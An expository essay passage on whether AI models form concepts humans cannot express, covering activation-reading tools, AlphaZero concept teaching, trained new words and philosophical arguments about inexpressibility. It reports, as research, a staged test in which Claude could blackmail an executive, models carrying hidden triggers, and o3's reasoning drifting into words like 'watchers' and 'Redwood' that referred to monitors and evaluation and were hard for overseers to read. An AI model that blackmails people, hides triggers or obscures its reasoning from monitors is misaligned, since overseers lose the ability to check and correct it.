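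The warm start and the penalty favour the ordinary meanings. After the warm start, the verbaliser already tends to write "rabbit" for rabbits, and the reconstructor tends to decode the word that way. If only one of them began to swap "rabbit" and "mouse", the errors would increase. Even if both swapped together, the penalty would rise, because the verbaliser would be writing "mouse" where it was originally very unlikely to.

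Without a warm start, this protection disappears. In some early runs, the verbaliser produced garbled text while the reconstruction score rose. The researchers haven't seen this in runs with a warm start, but they think it would probably happen with enough training.

The descriptions therefore get their ordinary meanings from summaries that another model wrote without seeing the activations. Opus 4.5 had to guess what a language model would be attending to, and the researchers acknowledge that their instructions deliberately led it towards a certain kind of answer. If the model under study used a distinction missing from Opus 4.5's guesses, the summaries would contain no words for it. Reinforcement learning could still find words for it, but only while staying fairly close to the style of the summaries.

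A high score can also come from quotation. Suppose the verbaliser copied out the whole text the model had read. The reconstructor is based on the same model, so it could calculate almost the same activation from the copy. The score would be nearly perfect, but we would have learned nothing about what the activation represented. The researchers used texts longer than the descriptions could be, which rules out full copying, but some descriptions do quote whole sentences.

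### Reading activations with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, the tool behind the soccer and spider experiments, doesn't need a trained translator. For each entry in a model's vocabulary, it finds a direction that tends to make the model more likely to write that entry, either immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the procedure:

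1. Researchers run the model on a text. They calculate how much a tiny change in each number of a middle-layer activation would change each number in the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later points. A table of such rates is called a Jacobian.
2. They average these tables over 1,000 texts. This keeps the effects that are common to many contexts and reduces those peculiar to one.
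3. They multiply an activation by the average table and apply the model's usual last step, which turns final-layer numbers into a score for each vocabulary entry. The entries with the highest scores are the readout.

For example, suppose adding 1 to an activation's first number raises the score for "spider" by 3 and the score for "eight" by 1. Adding 1 to its second number raises the score for "eight" by 2 and does not change the score for "spider". Ignoring some rescaling, the activation (2, 1) scores 6 for "spider" and 4 for "eight", so "spider" comes first in the readout.

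An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last step directly to a middle-layer activation. *J-Space* (2026), an article explaining the Jacobian lens, compares the two methods on a small Gemma model with 34 layers. For a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

The researchers estimated how much of an activation the word-linked directions account for by rebuilding activations as sums of positive amounts of a few of these directions. They stopped adding directions when the next one helped less than a random one would, typically after about 25. Those directions explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

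Anthropic's estimate of less than a tenth comes from this figure. *J-Space* points out that it is neither a share of the model's dimensions nor an amount of information. The figure also depends on the limit on how many directions can be used. If there were no limit and negative amounts were allowed, the directions could usually rebuild any activation exactly.

A small share of the variance can still have a large effect. For each of many concepts, the researchers built a direction from Claude's activations when someone asked about that concept. The word-linked part of a typical direction accounted for only 6–7% of its variance. They repeated the soccer experiment with items from several categories. Swapping the word-linked parts of two concepts put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remaining parts at the same strength.

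Other abilities depend much less on these patterns. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the word-linked pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage.

Longer words can come out as fragments. In a staged test, Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive, and "blackmail" appeared in the readout only as "black". Since the lens always returns vocabulary entries, a readout made of words isn't evidence that the model represents everything in words. The researchers couldn't make sense of some readouts, and they don't know whether these were noise, concepts that need several words, or real content they failed to recognise.

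The researchers also built a version for phrases. They trained a reconstructor to turn a phrase into a direction, based on the model's average activations just before it would use certain words. They then froze the reconstructor and trained a verbaliser to propose ten phrases for each activation. For the blackmail emails, the proposals included "expose his affair and". With the reconstructor frozen, the two can no longer swap "rabbit" and "mouse" together, and a verbaliser that swapped them alone would make more errors. The researchers expect this method to invent less than natural language autoencoders do, but it also reconstructs less of the activation. It explained 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that makes the figure hard to compare with 0.6 to 0.8.

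### What the unexplained part might be

A natural language autoencoder with a score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. This gap could have several causes other than untranslatable concepts, so it doesn't show that 30% of the model's concepts have no English translation.

| Possible source | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation that the model doesn't use | Replace activations with their reconstructions | The model behaves as before |
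| Detail that didn't fit | Allow longer descriptions | The score rises and the English stays readable |
| A weak translator | Train a better one, with the same limit on length | The score rises and the English stays readable |
| Content without words | Compare English with a free code that carries as much information | The code does better, and what it adds affects the model's behaviour on new texts |

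The first test needs many different texts and tasks, because an activation may matter for one task and not another. In the poem experiment, the researchers also replaced Opus 4.6's whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, but the model's behaviour didn't change. In the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the same kind of replacement at a layer known to be involved in planning rhymes consistently produced "mouse". The failure in Opus 4.6 could mean that the reconstruction lost something important, or that the plan was mainly stored elsewhere.

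The limited length of a description could account for much of the gap. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. At about four letters per token, a 500-token description carries around 2,000 bits. For an activation with 4,000 numbers, that is half a bit per number. If the numbers varied independently and by the same amount, each following a bell curve, no code using half a bit per number could explain more than half of their variance. Real activations have more structure, so a description can do better. But the example shows that a description can leave much of an activation unexplained even when every part of it is easy to put into words.

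The translators' scores were also still rising, by about the same amount each time the number of training steps increased by a given factor. But scores for different models are hard to compare. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 scored lower than those for two smaller Claude models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information that the researchers expected to find.

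Much of what the Jacobian lens leaves out is easy to describe. Claude can end lines of text at about the right width without any number words appearing in the readout. If someone asks how long a line is, number words appear and Claude gives the answer. So Claude was using the length, which can be expressed in English, even when the lens didn't show it. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features mostly outside the word-linked patterns. They found one for the variable in a loop that counts down and another for the first digit of a page range in a citation. These examples can't show that everything outside the patterns is describable, because they include only features that someone managed to label.

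People may be able to describe something that a model cannot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a hidden trigger, an input that makes them behave differently. Such a model may be unable to put its trigger into words even when researchers can detect it by other methods. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, people can state it.

Comparing English with a free code would be the most direct test for content without words, but researchers would have to match the amount of information rather than the length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token in a free code can carry almost 17 bits, so about 120 tokens could carry as much as 500 tokens of English. If the free code still did better at that length, English would be a poor format for some of what the model represents. A longer English description might make up the difference, so this result alone wouldn't show that the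 content was inexpressible. Researchers could also let the verbaliser use a few invented words. If the same new word improved reconstruction across many unrelated texts, it would probably mark a distinction that English has no short name for.

The explained part of an activation could also contain untranslated content. For the imaginary direction that is active for certain proofs, musical passages and social exchanges, the verbaliser might accurately describe one of the proofs without mentioning what it had in common with the music. Since the reconstructor is based on the same model, reading about the proof could activate the direction there too. The score would then count the direction as explained, even though the description left out what it stood for.

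## Learning machine concepts instead of translating them

Chess coaches often teach an idea without defining it. They give a student several puzzles on the same theme, go through the solutions, and then test the student on new ones. People might also learn a network's concept from examples, even if nobody could describe it well in English. Kuhn's distinction between learning a language and translating it allows for this.

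### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess and become stronger than any person. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

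AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search program that uses these evaluations to explore how the game might continue. The search produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that the reason for a preference would appear as a direction in the network's activations, so positions along the preferred line should score higher on that direction than positions along a rejected line.

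For example, suppose the preferred line passes through the activations (2, 1) and (3, 0), and a rejected line passes through (1, 1) and (1, 2). On the direction (1, 0), the preferred line scores 2 and 3 and the rejected line scores 1 and 1, so this direction could be the concept. The direction (0, 1) fails because the preferred line scores 1 and 0 and the rejected line scores 1 and 2. The real activations had up to 16,384 numbers, so there were a huge number of directions to choose from. The researchers chose ones with as few non-zero numbers as possible. When a plan seemed designed to avoid something, they reversed the comparison.

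A direction could fit one position by coincidence, so the researchers searched for other positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They used these positions as puzzles for the concept, with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

Two filters then reduced the number of concepts:

1. **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one about the best move in fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. These students learned a concept faster from its own puzzles than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
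2. **Novelty.** The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main patterns in the network's activations during grandmasters' games, and then from those during AlphaZero's own games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both. Passing the second filter doesn't prove that an idea is new to people, because grandmasters may know a plan but rarely get the chance to play it.

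### Teaching the grandmasters

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each person. They first tried four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never described any concept or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

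| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least 0.3, given this average and the eight rises and two falls. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, though the evidence is weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

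It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they may just have started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who always search for unusual ideas. The experiment with earlier versions of AlphaZero included a comparison group that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the experiment with grandmasters did not, so we can't tell whether they learned a particular concept or something about AlphaZero's style. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random.

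It can be hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which let White give up a queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, White made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice.

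The researchers describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They warn that this description may miss much of the concept and that what the two puzzles have in common isn't immediately clear. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles before teaching and two of the four afterwards. The grandmaster may have learned the concept without translating it, or may have learned only a few tips that any coach could put into words, such as "consider a sacrifice even when there is no immediate attack", and an improvement of two puzzles is too small to show which.

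### What the teachability filter leaves out

The chess study shows, at most, that people can learn some concepts that AlphaZero has and they lack. It can't show that they could learn all of them, because the researchers removed nearly all the candidate concepts before anyone saw a puzzle. Similarly, a school that admits only children who have passed a French test can't use its pupils' results to find out how many children can learn French.

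The filter that rejected 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts was meant to find useful teaching material. It didn't measure how hard any concept was for people, so the figure doesn't show that those concepts are beyond us. The researchers expected many of the original directions to represent familiar ideas or to work in only one position. Others may have failed because no earlier version of AlphaZero lacked them enough to serve as a student.

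The student in the filter was also an earlier version of the teacher. Because it had the same design and had learned from the same kind of experience, it may have easily learned some concepts that would baffle a person, and failed to learn others that a person could grasp through an analogy. The method also considered only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and Schut and colleagues note that others may have a more complicated form.

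Chess may also be a favourable case. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. Grandmasters who study its play therefore start with many concepts in common with it. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones, and they describe the deeper representations as alien. That may be right, but the low scores could also mean that the network stores familiar concepts in a form the probes can't read, as happened with black and white discs in the Othello network.

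A fairer test would take a random sample of directions that affect AlphaZero's play, including ones that failed the filter. Several players would study each concept's puzzles, while others would study unrelated AlphaZero positions. A concept that nobody learned might still be learnable with more time or a better teacher. The grandmasters had limited time to study and couldn't query AlphaZero to find out why it hadn't chosen their moves.

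### The case for new words

The chess study used puzzles instead of words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will generally need new words. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. For example, researchers once found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give its concept a separate name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

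They also think new words would help researchers choose a useful level of detail. A complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed to help anyone understand the network, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up pieces for a better position" is too general to predict much. Words that stay in use tend to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. Words can also be combined. Someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat", which would be harder if every mention of a house needed a paragraph of description.

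The paper's title claims more than this argument supports. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that people may be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, though at length and awkwardly. Their argument is therefore mostly about convenience. Convenience can matter a great deal, since few people could do much mathematics if they had to replace "prime" with its definition every time.

In a first experiment with a concept that came from the machine, they asked Gemma to score its own answers and trained a new word to bring out the kind it scored highly. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for an "extremely good" answer, with the new word in place of "good", and 3.2 when they asked for an "extremely not good" one. The high-scoring recipe for tiramisu was effusive, and the low-scoring reply was a refusal to give a recipe. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from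 such examples, but the concept is still far from one that resists description.

### Asking a model what its new word means

The later experiments, which produced the odd synonym "lack", used seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. Hewitt and colleagues prepared 2,100 training examples for each concept. Every example had a question with a request for the new kind of answer, then two answers, one that showed the concept and one that was ordinary. Training made the model more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the second. It changed only the numbers that represent the new word, so the model behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent.

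The researchers then asked Gemma 12 questions about the word, such as what answers of this kind are like. A more powerful model condensed the replies into a single instruction. The researchers replaced the invented word with this instruction and checked whether Gemma behaved the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation. They did the same with single-word synonyms that Gemma had suggested. In the results, 0% means no change from Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% means the concept was as strong as in the training examples.

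| Concept | New word | Long explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long explanations did nearly as well as the words themselves, even though nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. But an explanation can score well without being accurate. The training examples for wrong answers came from a model instructed to make factual errors, but Gemma's explanation described outputs such as random single words, strings of characters and unhelpful replies. A person who followed it would write gibberish, which also counts as a wrong answer, so the explanation scored 127%.

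Some of the synonyms probably reflect the new word's starting point more than its meaning. Before training, each new word had the same numbers as an existing neutral word. The new word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The new word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". These five synonyms had almost no effect on how often Gemma wrote "like". But "identical", which Gemma also suggested for the short-answer word, reduced the average answer from 787 words to 381.

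An English speaker might partly understand why other synonyms had the effects they did. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering, perhaps because the word often appears in praise. The reply that contained "lack" is harder to defend as an explanation, because Gemma falsely said that the invented word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Yet "lack", which it listed as a synonym, did shorten its answers. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an account of the work for general readers, adds that "lack" matched the clipped tone of the trained word better than asking for a single sentence did. So "lack" captured something about the concept that the obvious English phrase missed, although "terse" would probably have conveyed it to a person.

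In plug-in evaluation, a language model reads the explanation, so an explanation can pass by getting the model to behave correctly even if it would mislead every human reader. To test whether people had learned the concept, researchers would have to give them the explanation and ask them to sort new answers.

People had also specified the concepts in English before training began. One later experiment came closer to a machine's own concept. Its new word stood for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, considered more probable than a reference answer. When the researchers used the word to ask Gemma for such answers, 67% qualified, compared with 28% when they gave it a few examples instead. People can state this concept, but they usually can't recognise an instance without running Gemini. The experiment tested whether the word could control Gemma, not whether anyone could learn what the answers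 had in common.

The same method could help with the imaginary direction that is active for proofs, music and social exchanges. Researchers could steer a model with it, collect the outputs, and train a new word on them. People could then use the word to ask for more examples and to combine the concept with others, for instance by requesting a recipe with the same quality. They might learn the concept from the examples even if the model's explanation was useless. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody yet knows when such explanations work, and suggests they may be less reliable for concepts with no close tie to particular words.

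### Unfamiliar words in written reasoning

Language models have developed some strange uses of English that nobody planned. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them partly by rewarding good results. If the reward depends only on the results, the wording of the steps can change as long as the results stay good.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes such changes in o3, a reasoning model, during a stage of training before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and more often referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model from outside the scenario it was given. Researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this, because each word looked ordinary in its sentence.

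The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, in varied ways that OpenAI found usually had something to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. In five test scenarios it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Someone who took the name literally would think the model had a theory about who was testing it.

Close reading therefore revealed a good deal about these words. "Watchers", for example, often meant something like "whoever is checking the answers", so the concept could be translated into English once someone had noticed the unusual sense. The researchers had learned it much as a newcomer learns slang, by seeing the word in many contexts.

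They have had less success with other words. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen, who worked on the study, lists "vantage", "gloom" and "marinade" among the terms whose use rose sharply during training. According to its summary, their use rose even faster on a test of difficult science questions than on safety tests, and their meanings shifted with context and never became fixed. This could mean that each word has several meanings, that it has a meaning nobody has identified, or that it often has none.

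In the forum discussion *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant compares o3's writing to private notes, which are unreadable to anyone else but not a new language. Another thinks its style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person, and points to passages such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", where the repetition seems to serve no purpose. One of the study's researchers replies that words began to change meaning before safety training, while the extreme repetition appeared mainly after it. If so, we shouldn't dismiss the changed meanings just because the repetitive passages look like filler.

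Participants also disagree about whether capable models tend to develop such language. Some point out that other companies' models, including more capable ones, write much more ordinary English. Others reply that those companies may have trained their models to produce readable reasoning, and that outsiders often can't tell. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model with a distinctive vocabulary that anyone can read. Without direct training on which words to use, the model came to favour terms such as "premise" and "reasoning" when it worked through a problem.

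Experiments could help distinguish a meaningful word from filler. Researchers could replace "marinade" in a line of reasoning with a proposed English equivalent or an unrelated word, or delete it, and let the model continue. If only the proposed equivalent preserved the model's usual answers, it would probably be a good translation. If the answers never changed, that use of the word probably contributed little.

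A meaningful word may still be hard to learn if its meaning keeps changing. The grandmasters studied a finished version of AlphaZero, whose concepts stayed the same between lessons. A reader who had learned "scoreboard" from o3's early reasoning would have misread many later uses of the word and had to relearn it.

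## Arguments that some machine concepts are beyond human expression

Nobody has yet demonstrated a machine concept that people can't express. The case that some exist rests on general arguments, and the most direct comes from Pierucci and colleagues. They define a xeno-representation as a distinction that a model represents and uses but that people can't adequately relate to concepts of their own. A model could have no xeno-representations and still be far more capable than people, have goals that alarm them, or propose ideas that nobody would have thought of.

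The definition doesn't specify how long the gap must last. Suppose a network had sorted metal samples by isotope in 1850, when nobody knew that atoms of the same element could differ in weight. Read literally, the definition would make this a xeno-representation until chemists discovered isotopes. But Pierucci and colleagues also suggest that people might be incapable of having some of these concepts, which is a much stronger claim.

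### Why researchers mostly find familiar concepts

Networks can organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts such as refusal, sentiment and truth. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. They argue that researchers mostly find what they look for. Probes and steering directions usually start from a human concept. Sparse autoencoders don't, but researchers still tend to judge the results by whether people can label them. Both practices can miss concepts that people don't already have.

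This is a good reason not to treat the familiar findings as a fair sample, but it isn't evidence that unfamiliar concepts exist. Training on human writing and human preferences would give language models many human concepts anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers could choose features by how much they affect a model's output, without looking at labels, and measure what share of them are hard to describe.

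Pierucci and colleagues offer only imaginary candidates for a concept beyond human expression. In one, researchers gradually steer a model from its representation of love towards its representation of one of Gödel's theorems. A halfway point always exists, just as (1, 2) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 4). Pierucci and colleagues accept that this is uninteresting unless the model uses the point in some way, for example if steering there changes its writing in the same way every time.

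Another imaginary feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes a computer program's result. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" roughly describes these, but the feature might represent something more precise. If so, researchers could refine the description by studying the cases it doesn't fit. That makes the feature a better candidate for a concept that needs a new word than for one that humans can't express.

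### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that possible properties outnumber possible descriptions:

1. A network's state at one layer is a list of activations. Any set of possible states counts as a property, such as the set of states in which the model is representing Paris.
2. A description is a finite string of symbols. We can put all such strings in an endless list, for example by length and then alphabetically. Each string describes at most one property, so we can list all the describable properties too.
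3. If activations can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many possible states. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain every set of things drawn from an infinite collection.
4. Some properties therefore have no description.

Given any list of properties, Cantor's proof constructs one that is not on it. Suppose the list of describable properties begins P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>3</sub>, and we pair each property with a different state. We then define a new property D that applies to the first state exactly when P<sub>1</sub> does not, to the second exactly when P<sub>2</sub> does not, and so on.

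| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P<sub>1</sub> | In | Out | In |
| P<sub>2</sub> | In | In | Out |
| P<sub>3</sub> | Out | Out | Out |
| D | Out | Out | In |

D differs from every property on the list in at least one place, so it isn't on the list.

We defined D, which is indescribable in the original language, using a rule that assigns a property to each description. If we could fully state that rule in the same language, D would be on the list at some position *n*, and state *n* would have to be both in D and not in it. So the rule for a language can't be fully stated in that language. We can state it in a richer language, and therefore describe D there, but some other property will be indescribable in that language.

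Every language therefore has some property it can't express, but it doesn't follow that there is a property no language can express. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Thomas Hofweber (2006), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, discusses properties that are inexpressible in the limited sense that present-day English has no predicate for them.

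### What the counting leaves out

The argument also applies to things other than networks. Schwarz, in *On the cardinality of worlds*, observes that the centre of a dart could land at any of infinitely many points on a continuous board, too many for English to express one by one. That is no reason to think the dartboard has alien concepts. The limit on expression also applies to anything that describes things in finite strings, including a language model describing itself, and not only to people.

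People can also express more with a single string than the argument allows. "The spot where that dart landed" can pick out a different point after every throw, because the circumstances help to fix what the words refer to. Some philosophers would reject the argument's earlier step of treating every set as a property. *Possible predicates and actual properties* discusses Bob Hale's view that a property exists only if a predicate for it could exist. Hale concluded that there are no more properties than we could list.

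A more serious problem is that a real network has only finitely many states, as Pierucci and colleagues concede, so the question becomes how long a description must be. A counting argument still applies here. With 20 possible states there are 1,048,576 properties, but only 1,023 strings of 0s and 1s are shorter than ten digits, so fewer than one property in a thousand can have a description that short. In general, most properties of N states need a description of about N digits, which is about as long as a list marking each state "in" or "out".

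But the properties a network uses are far from typical. A layer of 4,000 numbers, each stored in 16 binary digits, has 2<sup>64,000</sup> possible states, a number more than 19,000 digits long. Describing a typical property of these states would take about 2<sup>64,000</sup> binary digits. A network with 7 billion weights, stored the same way, takes up only about 112 billion binary digits. Anything it can compute has a description no longer than the network itself plus a short note saying where in the network to look. Networks can therefore use only a tiny minority of the possible properties, those with unusually short descriptions.

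The method Pierucci and colleagues propose for finding xeno-representations creates another difficulty for the argument. They count "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t" as a description. They also require researchers to have a repeatable procedure for locating a representation before they study it. Such a procedure can be written down, so any representation that researchers locate has a description in the sense the argument uses. This research could therefore never find the properties that Cantor's proof leaves undescribed.

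The paper says that whether trained models have xeno-representations is an empirical question, and that its proof concerns only the larger space of possible properties. The description of a real network's concept could be as short as a phrase that people can use or as long as a printout of 7 billion weights, which would fill 14 million pages at 500 weights to a page. The counting argument doesn't show where in that range a network's concepts lie.

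### Three kinds of alien content

The philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider whether a machine's content might differ from ours in kind. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, crime statistics and traffic data for the cause. It identifies a single factor, present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. This could be an unnamed disease, or it could be a cause that doesn't fit categories like "disease" or "violence", so that people wouldn't know what sort of thing they were looking for.

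A follower of Davidson might reply that we could always interpret such a system. Cappelen and Dever answer that we might recognise that it was sorting things into categories without having any categories that match its own. The usual method of interpretation also relies on a speaker's beliefs, desires or rational actions, and an AI system might have none of these.

Eklund divides their examples into three kinds. The first, which includes the unknown cause of death, consists of odd predicates like Goodman's "grue" and "bleen". "Grue" means green or blue depending on when someone first examines the thing, and "bleen" swaps the two colours.

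| First examined | Colour | Goodman's word |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | Green | Grue |
| Before 2100 | Blue | Bleen |
| Later or never | Green | Bleen |
| Later or never | Blue | Grue |

We can also read the table from right to left. To someone who grew up with Goodman's words, "green" would mean grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise. Speakers of either vocabulary would see the other's words as artificial combinations, even though the two vocabularies translate exactly. Eklund accepts that some such predicates could be too strange for people ever to learn in practice. He doesn't call a language alien for having them, because they still work in sentences as predicates, just as "green" does.

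The second kind involves unfamiliar grammatical categories. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI that keeps redesigning its own maps, mixing distance, time and politics in one layout, until nothing in them works like a name or a predicate. We already have a mild example. In *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), Eklund points out that predicate logic is alien relative to propositional logic. Propositional logic treats "Every dog is a mammal" as a single unit, so it can't show why this sentence and "Rex is a dog" together imply "Rex is a mammal". Predicate logic can, because it has separate symbols for Rex, for being a dog and for "every".

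The third kind is content without truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an early language model, GPT-3, might write what look like English sentences while expressing only constraints on probabilities. For example, "It will rain" might serve to raise the odds of rain from 1:1 to 3:1, without being true or false. Eklund notes that some philosophers already think moral statements have no truth conditions, so this kind of content is partly familiar. He finds it stranger to suppose that a language could describe the world, as our factual statements do, using sentences that are neither true nor false.

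Content of this third kind may still be easy to explain. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating anything. "I am in pain" doesn't mean quite the same, but someone who takes one for the other will usually understand the speaker. Cappelen and Dever call this bridging. The change in the odds of rain is even easier to explain because we can state it exactly in numbers.

### When a difference is only superficial

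It is easy to invent a language that merely looks alien. Eklund discusses the string "Socrates Plato", which the philosopher Peter Sullivan had used as an example of a non-sentence. We could adopt a convention that putting two names side by side means that they name the same person. "Socrates Plato" would then be an ordinary false statement, "Socrates is Plato", written without the "is".

Eklund's harder example comes from Agustín Rayo, who describes a language whose symbols all belong to one category. A string of symbols picks out a set of possible situations, somewhat as coordinates pick out a place, and no symbol names or describes a thing.

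A similar toy language has two words, "ba" and "bo". Its speakers list the possibilities for tomorrow's weather in a fixed order: dry and calm, wet and windy, dry and windy, wet and calm. "Ba" means that the weather will be in the first half of the remaining possibilities, and "bo" means that it will be in the second half. "Ba bo" therefore means that tomorrow will be wet and windy, and "bo ba" means that it will be dry and windy. English can translate both sentences exactly, although neither word means "wet" or "windy".

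Eklund questions whether, in examples like Rayo's, matching strings with situations is enough to make the strings represent anything, and whether the language is as alien as it looks. We have just explained "ba" in English as an instruction to keep half of a list, so it may be a familiar instruction in an unfamiliar form.

*Three Kinds of Alienness* describes a dilemma for anyone who presents an example of an alien language. If they explain an alien sentence in ordinary language, it looks familiar, but if they use alien symbols, we can doubt whether the symbols mean anything. Davidson had a similar complaint about relativists who explained other conceptual schemes in English. Eklund thinks the dilemma makes alien languages hard to illustrate but doesn't show that they are impossible. He thinks they are possible mainly because he sees no good reason why every language should work like the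 familiar ones. That is a reasonable argument for their possibility, but it doesn't make it likely that any existing network has such a language.

One way to settle the second doubt would be to look at how a speaker of the toy language thinks. The difference would be superficial if the speaker mentally converted "ba bo" into something like "wet and windy", but deeper if the speaker's thoughts also worked by halving lists. Eklund mentions this approach without endorsing it. It suits networks better than imaginary aliens because researchers can examine a network's internal steps, though they would again face rival descriptions of those steps. Mahant (2025), in a review of Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, raises the related worry that we can observe only symbols, never their content, so we need further assumptions to tell when content differs. Without them, even ordinary English sentences might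 express alien contents.

### The case that everything is expressible

Jerrold Katz, who defended appeals to bilinguals against Quine, held that every human language can express every proposition. He called this principle effability. It applies to whole sentences, so a language that lacks a particular word is not a counterexample.

*Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* notes that nobody can prove effability, though a single counterexample would refute it, and maintains that every attempt to find one has failed. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, is less confident. Linguists have reported that Nez Perce has no way to express "must" and that traditional Warlpiri has no numbers. Enos thinks such cases cause severe trouble for Katz's principle as stated, but finds the evidence hard to interpret and leaves open whether a weaker version holds.

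The dartboard is also a problem for the exact principle, because there are more propositions of the form "the dart landed at exactly this point" than there are English sentences. A defender could reply that circumstances help fix what a sentence means, as when someone points at the board. Effability would then apply to what speakers can convey on an occasion, which Enos distinguishes from what the sentences of their language mean by themselves.

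Even if Katz was right, his principle would cover a network's pattern only if the pattern contributed to something true or false, so it doesn't apply to Eklund's third kind. It is also unclear what counts as expressing something in English once people add words to it. Enos concludes that the question about human languages is badly posed, partly because public languages have no precise boundaries.

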